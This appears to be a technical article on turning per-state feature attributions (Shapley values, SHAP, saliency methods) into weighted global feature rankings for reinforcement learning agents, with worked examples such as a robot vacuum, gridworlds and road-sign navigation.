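# Combining local feature attributions into a weighted global ranking of features for reinforcement learning agents

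## From single decisions to a ranking of features

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take a sequence of actions. People who build or audit such a program often want to know which inputs drive its behaviour. Many explanation methods score how much each input contributed to a single decision. A global feature ranking combines thousands of these scores into one ordering of the inputs, and a weighted ranking gives some decisions more weight than others.

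### The agent and its world

The program that steers a robot vacuum cleaner is an *agent*. At every step the agent receives a *state*, a description of its current situation. The state consists of *features*, which here are the battery charge, the dirt sensor reading, and the distances to the nearest wall and to the charging dock. The agent picks an *action* (go forward, turn left, turn right, or head for the dock), the situation changes, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. The designers set the reward, for example one point for each patch of dirt the robot cleans and minus fifty for running out of battery in the middle of the room. One cleaning run is an *episode*.

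The *return* is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted: G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action, and training is a search for a policy with a high expected return. The *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) also uses this standard definition. If a cleaning robot has 5% charge left and its dock is across the room, heading for the dock has a far higher Q-value than continuing to clean. If it is in the middle of an open carpet with a full battery, turning left and turning right have nearly the same Q-value.

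The *visitation distribution*, which matters a great deal for averaging, is how often the agent is in each state when it follows its policy. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) calls it the steady-state distribution. The vacuum cleaner spends most of its time on open carpet and perhaps a few seconds per run at 5% charge. The distribution depends on the policy as well as the room, so an agent that always heads home at 30% will hardly ever reach 5%.

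### Scores for one state

A *local attribution* is a score for how much one feature contributed to the agent's output in one state. Suppose that at 5% charge the vacuum cleaner heads for the dock with probability 0.9, while its average probability of doing so is 0.1. An attribution method might credit 0.7 of the 0.8 difference to the battery charge, 0.1 to the distance from the dock and nothing to the dirt sensor. Methods that use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, produce scores that add up to the difference in this way. Gradient methods instead measure how fast the output would change if the feature changed slightly.

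Scores like these explain reasonably well why the agent went home at a particular moment. They are a poor guide to what it relies on in general, and collecting more of them doesn't help much because there are soon too many to read. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated walking robot with 27 features and 8 action dimensions. Each action dimension has its own set of scores, so a single state yields 216 scores, and the 1,000 states that the team scored yield 216,000. Beechey and colleagues make the same point about cognitive load when they turn from single states to behaviour in general.

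Reading a small selection of states doesn't solve the problem either. A dozen picked at random from the vacuum cleaner's log will nearly all be open carpet, and anyone picking by hand will choose the states that caught their eye. A feature's score also varies from state to state. The battery charge gets 0.7 in one state and roughly zero in the two hundred before it, so whether it counts as important depends on how those scores are combined.

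### The weighted average

Most ways of adding them up are cases of one formula. The global importance of feature *i* is

$$I_i = \frac{\sum_{s} w(s)\, g\big(\phi_i(s)\big)}{\sum_{s} w(s)}$$

Here *s* runs over the states in a sample, φᵢ(s) is the local attribution of feature *i* in state *s*, *g* is a function of that attribution, such as its absolute value, and *w(s)* is the non-negative weight of the state. Dividing by the total weight turns the sum into an average, so doubling every weight doesn't change the result, and a sample of 500 states gives scores on the same scale as a sample of 50,000. Sorting the features by *I* gives the ranking.

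Beechey and colleagues propose a closely related measure, the expected attribution over a distribution of states and actions that the analyst chooses. They point out that this choice determines what kind of insight the analyst gets, since the distribution can cover the agent's whole experience, concentrate on salient states, or include only states in which some feature has a particular value. The formula above leaves four choices to the analyst, and two analysts who choose differently can get different rankings from the same agent.

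φ can explain the vacuum cleaner's decision to go home, its estimate of the points still to come, or the points it actually collects. A feature can matter for one of these without mattering for another. Engelhardt and colleagues warn that a feature important for an action may not be important for the return.

The choice of *g* determines how signs and scales are handled. Low charge raises the probability of docking and high charge lowers it, so the battery's scores partly cancel if the average keeps their signs. Taking absolute values prevents this but discards the direction of each effect. Scale becomes a problem when an agent has several outputs, because a wheel speed and a probability have no common unit.

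The weights *w* can be equal, or they can be larger in states where the choice of action matters more. A common measure of how much the choice matters is the Q-gap, the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state.

The last choice is the sample of states, which is easy to overlook because it looks like data collection. If the analyst records states as the agent visits them, common situations appear in the sum many times, so equal weights give an average over the visitation distribution. If the analyst draws states at random from everything the sensors could report, equal weights count every possible situation equally, including those the agent never reaches. People call both averages "unweighted", although they measure different things.

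### Equal weights in practice

Researchers commonly set every weight to one. Engelhardt and colleagues start from the usual definition, the unweighted mean of absolute SHAP values over N states. SHAP is a family of methods and a software package for approximating Shapley values.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) ranks the features of an agent that controls up to three air compressors in a simulation that the team fitted to a real factory. The features are the tank pressure, a forecast of air demand over the next few time steps, and the current level of each compressor. The team generated 800 random states, computed the size of the gradient of the agent's output with respect to each feature in each state, and took the plain average for each feature. They did the same with absolute SHAP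 values over 120 randomly sampled states. Pressure ranked first by both methods in all four set-ups.

The rankings agreed less below first place. With three compressors and a three-step forecast, SHAP ranked the level of one compressor above the nearest demand forecast, while the gradients ranked that forecast above every compressor level. The two averages use different attribution methods and different states, so it's hard to say which difference caused the disagreement. Neither average weights states by how often the controller visits them. A good controller keeps the pressure in a fairly narrow band, but a random state well outside that band counts as much here as one the controller visits often.

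In *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026) trained an agent to start from a classified case, such as a loan applicant, and change one feature at a time until the classifier's prediction flips. They studied whether giving the agent the classifier's current prediction as an extra feature helps it. They ran the trained agent on test cases, recorded every state it visited, and drew a random subset of those states. They then scored each state in the subset with SHAP and with LIME (a method that fits a simple model to the outputs around one input) and averaged the scores with equal weights.

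SHAP ranked the verdict first in five of seven datasets and in the top three in the other two. LIME ranked it first in four datasets and outside the top five in two. These rankings average over situations the agent meets, but a random draw from all recorded states favours long episodes, because a forty-step case contributes forty states and a two-step case contributes two. The ranking therefore gives more weight to cases the agent found hard, which a reader of the bar chart may not expect.

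Researchers still average absolute attributions over many states. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, collected the states that game-playing agents visited over 1,000 episodes and reported the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature. One of their three Ms. Pac-Man agents always took the same action, and its mean values were negligible. This is the correct result, because an agent that always takes the same action relies on no feature.

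### Why some states might count for more

Research on explaining reinforcement learning agents has mostly studied important features and critical moments separately. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) places the methods for finding each in separate families. A weighted ranking combines the two by weighting the feature scores from each moment by how critical that moment is.

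The motive for weighting is that most of what an agent does may be routine. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls a state routine if the distribution of the episode's return is the same whichever of its usual actions the agent takes there, and critical otherwise. It defines *decision density* as the expected share of critical states in an episode. In its example of a coding agent repairing a bug, the choice of which file to patch changes the odds of success. Once the agent has decided to look at the test failures, running the whole test suite or only the failing test makes almost no difference. *DiVeR* (2026) gives a robot example in which moving freely through empty space is routine and the moment before a grasp is critical.

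*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly single decisions affect the final reward of a language model agent that answers questions by searching the web. For each of 294 states from 70 tasks, it resampled the agent's action, let the agent continue deterministically, and recorded how much the final reward varied. The reward hardly varied in over half of the states, but its standard deviation was above 0.4 in about a tenth of them.

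These figures come from one agent on one kind of task, and the measurement compares only actions that the agent itself might take. A robot vacuum that reliably returns to its dock at 5% charge would show no variation in that state, so the state would be classed as routine, although continuing to clean would be ruinous. Pernot and Retault's definition has the same limitation. The figures therefore probably understate how many states there are in which a wrong action would do damage. That calls for care about what a weight measures, but it hardly justifies treating all states alike.

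*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) also provides some indirect evidence for weighting. In its user study, people who saw an agent's important states understood the agent better than people who saw random states, but the participants watched behaviour and did not see a ranking of features.

A made-up case shows how much can hang on it. Say the vacuum cleaner's log holds 1,000 states, 950 on open carpet and 50 with a low battery, with these mean absolute attributions:

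| Feature | Open carpet (950 states) | Low battery (50 states) | Average, equal weights | Average, low-battery states weighted 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt sensor | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Battery charge | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

With equal weights, the dirt sensor looks about six times as important as the battery. With a weight of 20 on the low-battery states, the battery ranks higher. The order switches at a weight of roughly 11, so an analyst could choose the ranking by choosing the weight. The weight therefore needs a justification that does not depend on the ranking it produces.

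Weights don't always matter this much. For any feature, the gap between the weighted and the unweighted average is

$$I_i^{\text{weighted}} - I_i^{\text{equal}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(w,\, g(\phi_i)\big)}{\bar{w}}$$

where the covariance runs over the sampled states and w̄ is the mean weight. If a feature's scores are about the same size in routine and in critical states, the covariance is near zero and weighting leaves its importance where it was. The ranking moves only when the agent leans on different features at the moments that count.

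Equal weights over visited states are also the right choice for someone who wants to know which features influence the agent most of the time. The timing of rewards matters too. The compressor agent's reward includes the cost of electricity at every step, so routine operation accounts for a large part of the return, and giving routine states less weight could hide what the energy bill depends on. The agent that flips verdicts gets its whole reward at the end of an episode, so the case for finding the few steps that decided the outcome looks much stronger there.

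## Choosing what the local scores explain

The analyst has to choose whether the local scores in the weighted average explain the agent's action, its estimated return or its actual return. The analyst also has to decide what the agent would do without a given feature because, as Qian and colleagues point out, a trained policy generally has no defined output for a state with parts missing.

### How Shapley values share out credit

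In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The rule needs a *characteristic function* v, which gives the earnings v(C) that any group C of members would achieve without the others. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in earnings at the moment of joining. The *Shapley value* of member *i* is the average of this credit over all possible orders of joining:

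$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

F is the full set of n members, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before *i*. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the rule with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their unequal seat counts.

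For an agent, the members are the features and v(C) is the agent's output when only the features in C are visible. Take the vacuum cleaner at 5% charge again, and suppose that only the battery charge and the distance to the dock affect its choice:

| Visible features | Probability of heading for the dock |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Distance to dock | 0.15 |
| Battery charge | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 |

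Adding the battery charge first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.75, a gain of 0.65. Adding it second raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.90, a gain of 0.75. Its score is the average of the two gains, 0.70. The distance raises the probability by 0.05 when added first and by 0.15 when added second, so its score is 0.10.

The two scores add up to 0.80, the difference between the full output and the *baseline*, which is the output with no feature visible. This property is called *efficiency*: Σφᵢ = v(F) − v(∅). Shapley values also satisfy *linearity*: φᵢ(αu + βv) = αφᵢ(u) + βφᵢ(v) for any two characteristic functions u and v. Because of linearity, a weighted average of Shapley values over many states equals the Shapley value of the weighted average output. This equality fails if one takes absolute values before averaging. Shapley proved that no other rule has both properties while also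 giving equal credit to members who always contribute equally and no credit to members who never change the earnings.

The main drawback of Shapley values is the computation they require, because every group of features must be evaluated for each state and each output. Four features form 16 groups, but the 27 features of the walking robot in Engelhardt and colleagues' study form about 134 million. The SHAP package therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of groups. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network that takes a state and outputs the scores of all its features. A global ranking needs scores for thousands of states, so training one network to produce them seems particularly worthwhile.

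### Saliency scores

Many studies of agents use scores that take less computation, such as *gradient saliency*, which scores a feature by the absolute derivative |∂f/∂sᵢ|, where f is the output of interest. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers and obtained the scores of all pixels from a single backward pass. Saulières lists several studies that apply variants of it to agents. Researchers also still use the plain version. For example, *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps only the pixels where the gradient of the Q-value is largest and masks the rest.

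A gradient measures only the effect of small changes. If the vacuum cleaner docks with probability 0.9 at any charge below 10%, the battery's gradient at 5% is zero, even though the low battery is the reason it docks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) also object that following a gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so the change it measures may have no physical meaning.

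They propose *perturbation saliency*, which alters part of the input and measures how far the output moves. Their agents play Atari video games and have two outputs, a set of raw action scores π_u (which the network converts into action probabilities) and an estimate V of the return. They blur a small region of the screen s to get s′, and compute

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(s) - \pi_u(s') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(s) - V(s')\big)^2$$

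In the tennis-like game Pong, just before a winning shot, the agent's paddle had high saliency and the ball had almost none. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the opponent and the ball moving predictably, which let the agent learn a fixed routine. Just after the shot, the saliency centred on the ball.

S_π combines the changes in all actions, so a feature can get a high score even if it has little to do with the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) shows this with a chess position in which White's best move is to trap a rook and a queen with a bishop. Removing White's queen makes every move worse by about the same amount. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move better. Neither piece explains the move White plays, but the older methods mark both as salient.

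Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), scores a feature in these steps:

1. It converts the Q-values into shares that add up to one, P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′), and computes the fall Δp in the share of the chosen action when the feature is removed.
2. It computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, before and after the removal, and measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
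3. It sets K = 1/(1 + D), so that K is close to one if the other actions kept their relative standing.
4. The score is the harmonic mean 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low whenever either part is low.

The queen scores low because Δp is small, and the pawn scores low because K is small. Puri and colleagues gave forty experienced players fifteen chess puzzles. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, and only 41% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, apparently because those maps highlighted too many unrelated pieces.

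Unlike Shapley values, these saliency scores do not add up to a known total. An average of squared changes in raw action scores can rank features, but it is hard to interpret as each feature's share of a total.

Even a single saliency method can rank the same inputs differently depending on which output it explains. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions that mattered most for the action scores were very different from those that mattered most for the estimated return. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) drew separate saliency maps for two parts of one network, one that estimates how good the situation is and one that estimates how much better each action is than the alternatives. According to *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (2021), the maps for the racing game Enduro show that the first part responds to the road and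 the second to an imminent crash.

### Behaviour, prediction and outcome

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek worked out what Shapley values mean for each of these outputs in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), and extended the analysis into a general framework in 2025. The framework has three targets, each with its own characteristic function. In the formulas below, S is a random state from the visitation distribution, and S_C = s_C means that S matches the current state s on the visible features.

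*Behaviour attributions* explain the probability π(s,a) of the action that the agent chose:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

When the battery reading is hidden, the vacuum cleaner's probability of heading for the dock becomes its average over all visited states with the same dirt reading and distances. The battery is fine in most of those states, so the probability drops. For a continuous action such as wheel speed, the average action is used instead of the probability.

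Beechey and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that see only the features in C. They also considered retraining the agent without the hidden features, or feeding it a special "missing" value. Retraining solves a different problem and may produce a quite different agent, and an agent that never saw the special value in training can't be expected to treat it as missing.

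*Prediction attributions* explain an estimate v̂ of the return, made by the agent or by someone watching it:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{v}(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Only the estimate changes when a feature disappears. The agent itself still sees everything and acts as before.

*Outcome attributions* explain the return that the agent can actually expect:

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G \mid S_0 = s\big]$$

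Here μ is a policy that uses only the visible features in state s and follows the original policy everywhere else. If the battery reading is hidden at 5% charge, the vacuum cleaner will probably keep cleaning, and any resulting loss of fifty points counts in the calculation. The reading is visible again in the next state, so missing one turn for home loses few points unless the charge was only just enough to get there. A later section covers hiding a feature in every state at once, which is a different measurement.

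Researchers often applied SHAP to agents before anyone had drawn these distinctions. Some applied it to a network that estimates returns and got prediction attributions, which readers can easily mistake for explanations of why the agent acted. Others applied it to policies that output a numeric code for a discrete action, and these codes have no meaningful average. If the vacuum cleaner's codes are 1 for turning left, 2 for turning right and 3 for docking, the average of turning left and docking is turning right. Explaining the probability of each action avoids this problem.

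Some questions fit none of the three targets. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of all queries. No single choice looks odd, and an explanation of the whole policy would mostly cover other behavior. They propose explaining any number that measures a pattern of action across many episodes, and suggest replacing the return with such a number in Beechey and colleagues' outcome method. They have not implemented this.

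### How the target changes the ranking

Gridworld-A, a tiny example from the 2023 paper, shows how much the targets can differ. The agent moves on four squares in two rows, and its features are its coordinates x and y. Every move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal, just beyond the upper row, adds 10. Going north is the best action in every state, yielding 8 points from states 1 and 2 in the lower row and 9 points from states 3 and 4 in the upper row. The agent visits all four states equally often, so the baseline for the estimated return is 8.5.

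In state 1, learning y first shows that the agent is in the lower row, which changes the estimate from 8.5 to 8. Learning x first leaves states 1 and 3 as possibilities. Their average is 8.5, so the estimate changes only when y is learned, again to 8. Both orders credit y with −0.5 and x with zero, so these are their Shapley values. By the same arithmetic, y gets +0.5 in the upper row. The mean absolute prediction attribution is therefore 0.5 for y and zero for x, and an analyst could conclude that the agent depends entirely on y.

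The agent goes north whatever it sees, so hiding y changes neither its action nor its return. The behaviour and outcome attributions of both coordinates are zero in every state. The prediction scores are still correct, because they measure how much each coordinate helps an observer tell how far away the goal is.

The road-sign example separates behaviour from outcome. A self-driving car reaches a junction from which both turns lead to its destination by equally long routes, and it follows the sign. Beechey and colleagues observe that the sign decides the turn and contributes nothing to performance. The 2025 version adds numbers and another junction. The first sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the second "left, 2 miles", and the features are the direction and the distance. Each move costs 1 point and arrival earns 10. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map and ends the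 episode. The direction and the distance get identical scores, because either is enough to tell the car which junction it has reached:

| Junction | Behaviour score of each feature | Prediction score of each feature | Outcome score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, 10 miles" | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| "Left, 2 miles" | +0.25 | +0.25 | +2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and the two features share the gain. The sign also lowers the estimated return from 8.5 to 8, because 10 miles is a long distance. The actual return is 8 either way. At the second junction, a car that cannot see the sign takes the wrong turn half the time, so its expected return is 4 points instead of 9.

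Both junctions contribute equally to the average behaviour score over the journey, but only the second contributes to the average outcome score. In a city with several kinds of sign, a kind found only at junctions like the first could rank highest for behaviour and lowest for outcome.

Sometimes a target gives no ranking. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is zero in every position and all nine squares have prediction scores of zero. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the two squares that make up the threat have the highest outcome scores, because without them the agent may fail to block it.

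The order can also change when the scores aren't zero. In one state of another small grid, x raises the probability of the best action more than y does, but x also makes the worst action more likely, so the two features have equal outcome scores.

### Filling in the hidden features

The formulas above fill in hidden features *conditionally*, using only states that are consistent with what is visible. SHAP usually fills them in *marginally*. It keeps the visible values and takes the hidden ones from a random other state, whether or not they fit together:

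$$v_{\text{marginal}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(s_C, S_{\bar{C}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Here f is the output to explain and C̄ stands for the hidden features. The two formulas agree if the features are independent, but the features in an agent's experience rarely are. For example, the vacuum cleaner may never have been at the far end of the flat with 2% charge, because it always turns back earlier, but marginal filling-in will create such states.

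Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal choice with the program f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. Suppose that the two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, conditional filling-in gives x₂ a credit of 0.5 if it comes first, because learning x₂ reveals x₁ and raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and zero if it comes second. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of the two, 0.25, although the program never reads x₂. Marginal filling-in correctly gives zero. Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, and that the way to measure a cause's effect is to set it and leave the others alone, as the marginal formula does. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees, and objects that the conditional formula counts correlation as causation.

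In the road sign example, the direction and the distance would each get 0.25 even if the car's program read only the direction, because conditional scores are the same for any two agents that act identically in every state they visit.

Conditional scores may have an advantage when a model depends on a feature indirectly. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but the marginal score for sex fell to zero while the conditional score stayed about the same. An auditor who relied on marginal scores would have approved the new version even though its predictions had barely changed.

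The marginal formula also depends on a model's outputs for inputs unlike any it was trained on, and those outputs may not be sensible. Frye and colleagues tested this on a program that detects outliers. They generated data with 20 features in which the first five made each outlier unusual, so the correct explanation was known. Marginal scores failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two thirds when it had more. Conditional scores failed far less often.

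Their example of a misleading global score uses two yes-or-no features, which they suggest thinking of as disease severity and treatment intensity. The label is whether the patient dies. Severe cases usually get intensive treatment, so patients who get it die more often, but among equally ill patients it slightly lowers the death rate. A feature's global score is its average contribution to the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and Frye and colleagues interpret it as the feature's share of the model's accuracy. Conditional filling-in gave both features a positive share, while marginal filling-in gave treatment a negative one, as if the model would be more accurate without it.

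A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose 40% of patients have a mild illness and light treatment, 40% have a severe illness and intensive treatment, and each of the other two combinations accounts for 10%. The chance of death under light treatment is 0.2 for mild cases and 0.9 for severe ones, and intensive treatment lowers both by 0.1. A model that has learned these chances gives intensive treatment a marginal score of −0.05 towards death, and light treatment +0.05. But 66% of intensively treated patients die, because most of them were very ill, so the score usually moves the prediction away from the actual outcome. The global value of treatment is therefore −0.016. With conditional filling-in, intensive treatment counts as evidence of severe illness, and the value is +0.027.

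The marginal scores in this example accurately describe the model's formula, in which intensive treatment lowers the predicted risk, but their average does not measure a feature's share of accuracy. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that neither the marginal nor the conditional formula is better in general and that the choice depends on the application. This seems right for agents too, though Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional formula because they see no way to interpret what a policy does in a state that cannot exist.

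Conditional filling-in takes more work than marginal filling-in, for which the analyst only has to supply a set of background states. It needs the distribution of the hidden features for every group of visible ones. Beechey and Şimşek avoid estimating those distributions by training a network to predict the policy's output from states in which a random group of features is masked. Many different states look the same under the mask, so the network's best prediction is their average output, which is the conditional value.

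### Matching the target to the question

A workable rule is to write the question down as a sentence about the agent, and to explain the quantity that the sentence mentions.

| Question about the vacuum cleaner | Scores to average |
|---|---|
| Which readings decide what it does? | Behaviour |
| Which readings change its forecast of the points to come? | Prediction |
| Which readings help it to earn points? | Outcome |
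| Which readings drive one habit, such as docking with a half-full battery? | A measure of that habit, as Rachum and colleagues propose |

The question usually also determines how to fill in the hidden features. Marginal filling-in comes close to showing how the existing program would respond to a faulty sensor whose readings don't fit the rest. The conditional formula is a better guide to whether the next model needs the sensor, because that depends on what information the other sensors lack. Frye and colleagues found some evidence for this using a classifier with ten features. They trained a new classifier for each of the 1,024 possible groups of features, and the average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional score. The match will probably be looser in reinforcement learning, because an agent that has to learn without a sensor may find a new strategy.

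The same rule helps in reading a published ranking. Bezold and colleagues explained the output of their compressor controller, so tank pressure ranked first because it affects the controller's commands the most. Their ranking doesn't show whether tank pressure also matters most for saving electricity, which is an outcome of those commands.

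## Handling signs, scales and several actions

The simplest way to combine local attributions is to average them with their signs kept (the *signed mean*), but for behaviour and prediction attributions this usually gives exactly zero for every feature, no matter how much the agent relies on that feature.

### Why the signed mean is zero

Beechey and colleagues prove this for behaviour attributions with conditional filling-in. For any policy π, any fixed action *a* and any feature *i*,

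$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\big[\phi_i(s,a)\big] = 0$$

Here p^π is the visitation distribution and φᵢ(s,a) is the feature's contribution to the probability of action *a* in state *s*. The proof takes three steps:

1. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of gains v_s(C ∪ {i}) − v_s(C), where v_s(C) is the probability of action *a* when only the features in C are visible. The weights depend only on the number of features in C, so they are the same in every state. The average Shapley value is therefore the same weighted sum of the average gains, E[v_s(C ∪ {i})] − E[v_s(C)].
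2. v_s(C) is itself an average of π(S,a), taken over the visited states that share the visible values of *s*. Averaging these group averages over all visited states gives the overall average: E[v_s(C)] = E[E[π(S,a) | S_C]] = E[π(S,a)]. The result is the same for every C.
3. The two terms in each average gain are therefore equal. Every average gain is zero, and so is their weighted sum.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's battery is low in a tenth of visited states. The vacuum cleaner heads for its dock with probability 0.82 in those states and 0.02 in the others, so the overall average is 0.1. Learning the charge before any other feature raises the probability by 0.72 in a tenth of the states and lowers it by 0.08 in the rest, so the average change is 0.072 − 0.072 = 0.

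Beechey and colleagues attribute the result to efficiency, but efficiency alone shows only that the averages of all the features add up to zero. Step 2 rules out nonzero averages that cancel out, such as +0.2 for one feature and −0.2 for another.

The proposition concerns one fixed action. In the road-sign example, all the behaviour scores were +0.25 because each was computed for the turn the car took. If the scores are instead computed for turning right at both junctions, each feature gets +0.25 at the first and −0.25 at the second, and the average is zero.

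The result also holds for prediction attributions, by the same proof with the estimated return v̂(S) in place of π(S,a). The direction and the distance on the road signs each had prediction scores of −0.25 and +0.25 at the two junctions, which again average to zero.

Outcome attributions can have a non-zero mean because step 2 fails for them. With some features hidden, the outcome value is still the expected return from the state *s* itself, whereas the other two targets use an average over states that look like *s*. In the road-sign example, each feature's outcome scores are 0 and +2.5, with a mean of 1.25. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether this mean is useful. By efficiency, the features' means add up to the average return the agent would lose by ignoring every feature in its current state, which seems a natural thing to measure. Positive and negative scores can still partly cancel.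 In a small grid from the same paper, knowing the y-coordinate raises the expected return by 2 points in one state and lowers it by about 0.17 points in another, where it makes the best action less likely.

### Marginal filling-in

Marginal filling-in combines the visible features of one state with the hidden features of another, so step 2 of the proof no longer holds. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) gives an example. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where each feature has mean zero and variance one, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The average output is 0.6 over real cases, but zero when x₁ and x₂ come from different cases, because the correlation disappears.

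Revealing x₁ first therefore lowers the average output from 0.6 to 0, and revealing it second raises the average from 0 to 0.6. The Shapley value is the mean of these two changes, so it averages to zero even though neither change does.

The same cancelling happens with any number of features. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) writes the marginal Shapley value as an average over pairs, each made up of the case to explain and a background case that supplies the hidden values. Swapping the two cases reverses the sign of the pair's contribution. If both cases come from the same distribution, each pair is as likely as its reverse, so every feature's signed mean is zero.

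The result does not hold when the background states and the averaged states come from different distributions. Främling (2023) points out in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* that the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, φᵢ(x) = cᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), where the mean is taken over the background states. Suppose the average battery charge is 50% in the background and 70% in the states that the vacuum cleaner visits. If charge is measured in percentage points, the battery's signed mean is 20 times its coefficient. A feature with the same mean in both sets gets zero even if its coefficient is huge, so the score mostly reflects how the two sets of states differ.

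Small differences are hard to avoid because analysts usually shrink the background data to save computing time. Engelhardt and colleagues compared backgrounds of 1 to 1,000 states and found that as few as five gave reasonably accurate local scores, especially when the states were cluster centres. But in a linear model, an error in the background mean shifts a feature's score by the same amount in every state, so scoring more states doesn't remove the shift from the signed mean. A small non-zero signed mean under marginal filling-in is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters.

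### What weights do to a signed mean

Unequal weights usually make the signed mean non-zero, which can look like a solution. Weighting shifts any average by the covariance of weight and score, divided by the mean weight w̄. With equal weights the signed mean is zero by the proposition, so for a feature's attribution φ and the state weight w, the weighted signed mean is just that shift:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\phi]}{\bar{w}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,\phi)}{\bar{w}} = \rho \cdot \frac{\sigma_w}{\bar{w}} \cdot \sigma_\phi$$

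where ρ is the correlation between weight and attribution, and σ_w and σ_φ are their standard deviations. The size of the feature's effect enters only through σ_φ. The correlation determines the sign, and can make the whole expression zero for a feature that matters a great deal. The middle factor measures how uneven the weights are, so more extreme weights can enlarge every score.

For example, a car might brake exactly when a sensor reports an obstacle, which happens in half of the states it visits. The baseline probability of braking is 0.5, so the sensor's attribution is +0.5 when it reports an obstacle and −0.5 when it reports a clear road. With equal weights, the signed mean is zero. If an analyst gives the obstacle states a weight of 1 and the clear-road states a weight of 3, perhaps because braking for no reason is dangerous on this road, the weighted signed mean is (1 × 0.5 − 3 ×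 0.5)/4 = −0.25. A reader could conclude that the sensor discourages braking, although the car's policy has not changed. Swapping the weights gives +0.25. The mean absolute value is 0.5 with any weights.

The weighted mean of −0.25 also depends on keeping the old baseline. Under the weighted distribution the car brakes in a quarter of cases, so the recomputed baseline is 0.25 and the scores become +0.75 and −0.25. Their weighted mean is (1 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25)/4 = 0. This is another case of the proposition, which holds for any distribution as long as the baseline, the filling-in and the average all use that same distribution.

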